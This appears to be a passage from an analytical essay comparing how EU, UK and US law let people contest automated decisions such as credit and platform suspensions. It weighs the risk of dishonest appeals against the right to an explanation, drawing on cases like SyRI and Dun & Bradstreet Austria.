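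The GDPR does little to deter applicants from lying. A bank can charge a fee or refuse to act if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it must show that the request is one or the other. Marta's request, which cites an invented pay rise, would not meet this standard because the bank would have to ring her employer to discover the lie. She might face punishment under national fraud law, but not under the GDPR. A bank that ignores her rights, by contrast, risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

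In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would make it easier to automate decisions about contracts and would keep the right to contest those decisions. In May 2026, *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Legance, described the GDPR part of the package as still contested. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that member states were working on a compromise and that the European Parliament would consider the file next. Article 22 still had its original wording at that point.

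### What the decision maker has to explain

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known in court as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked the agency how it had assessed her, it sent her information suggesting her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her verify this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

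The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires less. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form CK can understand. The judges thought neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. If the agency had used one assessment for the phone company and given CK another, it would also have to explain the difference.

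According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest decisions. But telling someone what would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation, which carries the risk of post-hoc gaming described earlier. The judges did not discuss that risk. CK has a separate right to see her own data, so she can check it for wrong entries.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that member states can't settle the question in advance.

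A lender that fears gaming could try the same route by arguing that its formula is valuable because applicants don't know it. The authority could then look for errors without telling Marta the threshold. How well this will work is uncertain. In Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm expects disputes about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities.

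Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess credit, benefits, job applications and university admissions, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't give her a right to have the decision reversed.

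The right to an explanation in Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation then postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* summarises the political agreement behind the regulation. It lists new dates for Article 26(11), which requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but it doesn't mention Article 86. The right to an explanation has therefore probably applied since August 2026, though a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

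### Secrecy in the SyRI case

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked government files to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Its risk model gave points for suspicious signs, with more points for rarer ones, and reported people above a threshold for possible investigation. When a group of civil society organisations challenged SyRI in court, the government refused to disclose the model or the signs it looked for, even to the judges, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct to game the system.

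The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) struck down the rules on SyRI for violating the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem that the government had good reason to fight. But secrecy about the model prevented them from checking the government's claims that it was a simple decision tree and that officials had validated it. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, since officials could keep one for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it.

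The judges were also concerned about discrimination. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody outside the government could check whether the model used poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

The judges objected to secrecy without compensating safeguards, such as an independent review of each project before it starts. They did not reject the claim that people would adapt to a published model, and they refused to order the government to give its models to the organisations that had sued. A law that kept the model from the public but let an independent body examine it might therefore have survived, at least on this point. The CJEU later chose a similar solution for trade secrets.

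Disclosure would have helped fraudsters more with some signs of fraud than with others. In an earlier Dutch project called Waterproof, officials used water consumption to check the living situation of people on social assistance. Someone who claimed to live in an empty flat could pass that check by leaving a tap running. Another sign was a bank account that the tax authority knew about and the social assistance office did not. A recipient who learned of that comparison couldn't alter the tax authority's records, but he could declare the account, which is what the government wanted.

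The organisations proposed requiring stricter proof when people apply, so that officials would have less to investigate later. The judges replied that the organisations had not shown such checks would make SyRI unnecessary. Stricter proof would also shift some of the burden from people under suspicion to everyone who applies.

### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but has since rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. The new version took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

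The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires a firm that makes a significant decision by computer alone to give the applicant information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The articles it adds don't specify what she has to prove or what happens if she lies. A minister can add requirements by regulation, and could use this power to set rules on evidence.

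The act makes an exception for law enforcement. An authority doesn't have to inform someone about a decision or hear her objections if doing so would hinder the detection of crime. It must instead reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Since there is no appeal, the person concerned can't use one to deceive the authority, but she also can't point out mistakes that only she could identify.

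Firms still have little official advice on handling a disputed fact. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted in spring 2026 on draft guidance that covers how to let people contest decisions. In its summary, *Automated decision making* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expected a statutory code of practice later that year.

In hiring, the more basic problem is that candidates may have no way to appeal. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* summarises a report in which the ICO found that employers often rely on automated tools without effective human oversight and don't consistently let candidates challenge the results. An employer without a working appeals process avoids false appeals but also never hears from candidates it rejected by mistake.

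### Credit disputes in the United States

American law on credit reports places more of the risk on the institutions that hold the data. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a credit bureau to reinvestigate an entry for free when a consumer disputes it, normally within 30 days. If nobody can verify the entry, the bureau has to change or delete it, so the dispute succeeds even without proof that the entry was wrong.

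A consumer can get an investigation without proving that the disputed entry is wrong, but she may need that proof to get compensation if the investigation is bad. In a court brief, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2006) argued that consumers should be able to sue over a missing or inadequate reinvestigation without such proof, because the reinvestigation is how the bureau is supposed to find out whether the entry is wrong. The brief presents only one side of the case. In *DeAndrade v. Trans Union* (2008), a federal appeals court disagreed with this view and required proof of an actual inaccuracy. Under this ruling, a bureau has less to fear from a careless investigation, since consumers who lack proof can't win damages.

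The law's main defence against abuse is an exception for disputes that are frivolous or irrelevant. Under the official text on GovInfo, a bureau can end an investigation for reasons that include the consumer not supplying enough information. The bureau must then tell her its reasons and what information it needs, so an honest consumer who left something out can try again, but so can a dishonest one.

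The government web page *What is a frivolous or irrelevant dispute?* explains that if she disputes an entry directly with the lender, the lender can also dismiss a repeat of a dispute it has already handled properly. Federal rules also let lenders disregard letters they reasonably believe came from a credit-repair firm. This saves lenders from having to investigate mass mailings, whether or not the disputes in them are true.

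None of these tests depends on whether the consumer is lying. A false dispute passes all of them if it is detailed and original, and an honest one may fail for lack of detail.

The act makes lying riskier when a consumer reports identity theft. A bureau must block the disputed debts within four business days, much sooner than it must settle an ordinary dispute. In return, the consumer must submit proof of identity and an identity theft report filed with a law enforcement agency, and she can be prosecuted if the report is false. The bureau can also lift the block if she misrepresented the facts. This design suits honest victims if they can file the report easily and don't fear prosecution for an innocent mistake.

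### Suspending people who complain too often

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to complain when their content is removed or their account is suspended. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Suspended sellers like those in Du and colleagues' study could use this right if their marketplace operated in the EU.

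The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the content was lawful and within the platform's rules, or that the user's conduct did not justify the measure. The seller therefore has to supply reasons, and usually evidence, but the article doesn't require particular documents. The platform can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software, and qualified staff must supervise them.

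Article 23 deals with abuse. If someone frequently files manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must stop processing that person's complaints for a reasonable period. This is a duty, not just a power, and it comes with safeguards:

- The platform has to warn the person first.
- It has to judge each case on its facts, including the number of unfounded complaints, their share of all the person's complaints, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention.
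- Its terms and conditions have to explain the policy, with examples and the length of the suspension.

Counting both the number and the share of hopeless complaints protects people who have many reasons to complain. Suppose one seller files 100 complaints, of which 10 are hopeless, and another files 10, all hopeless. Both have wasted the same amount of the reviewers' time, but the first has also raised 90 matters that deserved attention, and a suspension would block complaints like those too.

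The introduction to the act describes a complaint as manifestly unfounded if a layperson can tell, without substantive analysis, that it is unfounded. A complaint supported by a convincing forged invoice doesn't fit that description, although a sincere but hopeless one, like many of the appeals in the school choice experiment, may. The sanction is therefore better at limiting the volume of complaints than at deterring dishonesty.

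It also has little effect on someone who expects to appeal only once, because the penalty F in the earlier deterrence condition is close to zero for that person. The penalty is larger for a marketplace seller with hundreds of listings.

Under Article 21, users who lose can take the dispute to an independent settlement body. If they lose there too, they generally don't have to reimburse the platform's costs unless the body finds that they manifestly acted in bad faith.

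Platforms have to publish how many suspensions they impose for unfounded complaints. A platform may report few suspensions because its users are honest, its staff are lenient, or its dishonest users are good at avoiding detection.

### Who bears the risk of a lie

The table compares the procedures at the points where a dishonest appeal could succeed or fail.

| Procedure | What the person has to supply | If nobody can settle the facts | Consequence of an abusive or false claim |
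|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision, GDPR | Not specified | Not specified | Fee or refusal, if manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Correcting data, GDPR | Evidence that the authority can reasonably require | Not specified | Fee or refusal, if manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Contesting a decision, UK act | Not specified | Not specified | None in the new articles |
| Credit dispute, US | Enough detail to investigate | The entry is changed or goes | Dismissal, if frivolous |
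| Identity theft block, US | Proof of identity and an official report | The block usually stays | Removal of the block, possible prosecution |
| Platform complaint, EU | Sufficient grounds for reversal | The decision usually stands | Suspension, if frequent and manifestly unfounded |

The American credit dispute comes closest to presuming honesty. This presumption is easier to justify for debts than for most other facts, because the lender that reported a debt ought to have a contract and a payment history. If it can't produce them, the entry may well be wrong. The same rule would work badly for Marta's new job. The bank has no records about her future employer, so if it had to disprove every employment contract, anyone who could forge one would win their appeal.

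A legislator could assign the burden of proof according to who holds the evidence. If Marta says that a court judgment in her file belongs to someone else, the bank should have to show that it is hers. If she relies on a contract that the bank has never seen, she should have to produce it and let the bank confirm it with the employer. The GDPR and the British act allow this division but do not require it, so a bank can instead demand proof of everything, or demand none and reject whatever it doubts.

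Every sanction for abuse, except the one for identity theft, applies only to complaints that are obviously bad, repeated or incomplete. A person who tells one plausible lie in one appeal usually risks only a second refusal, unless the lie amounts to fraud and prosecutors can prove it.
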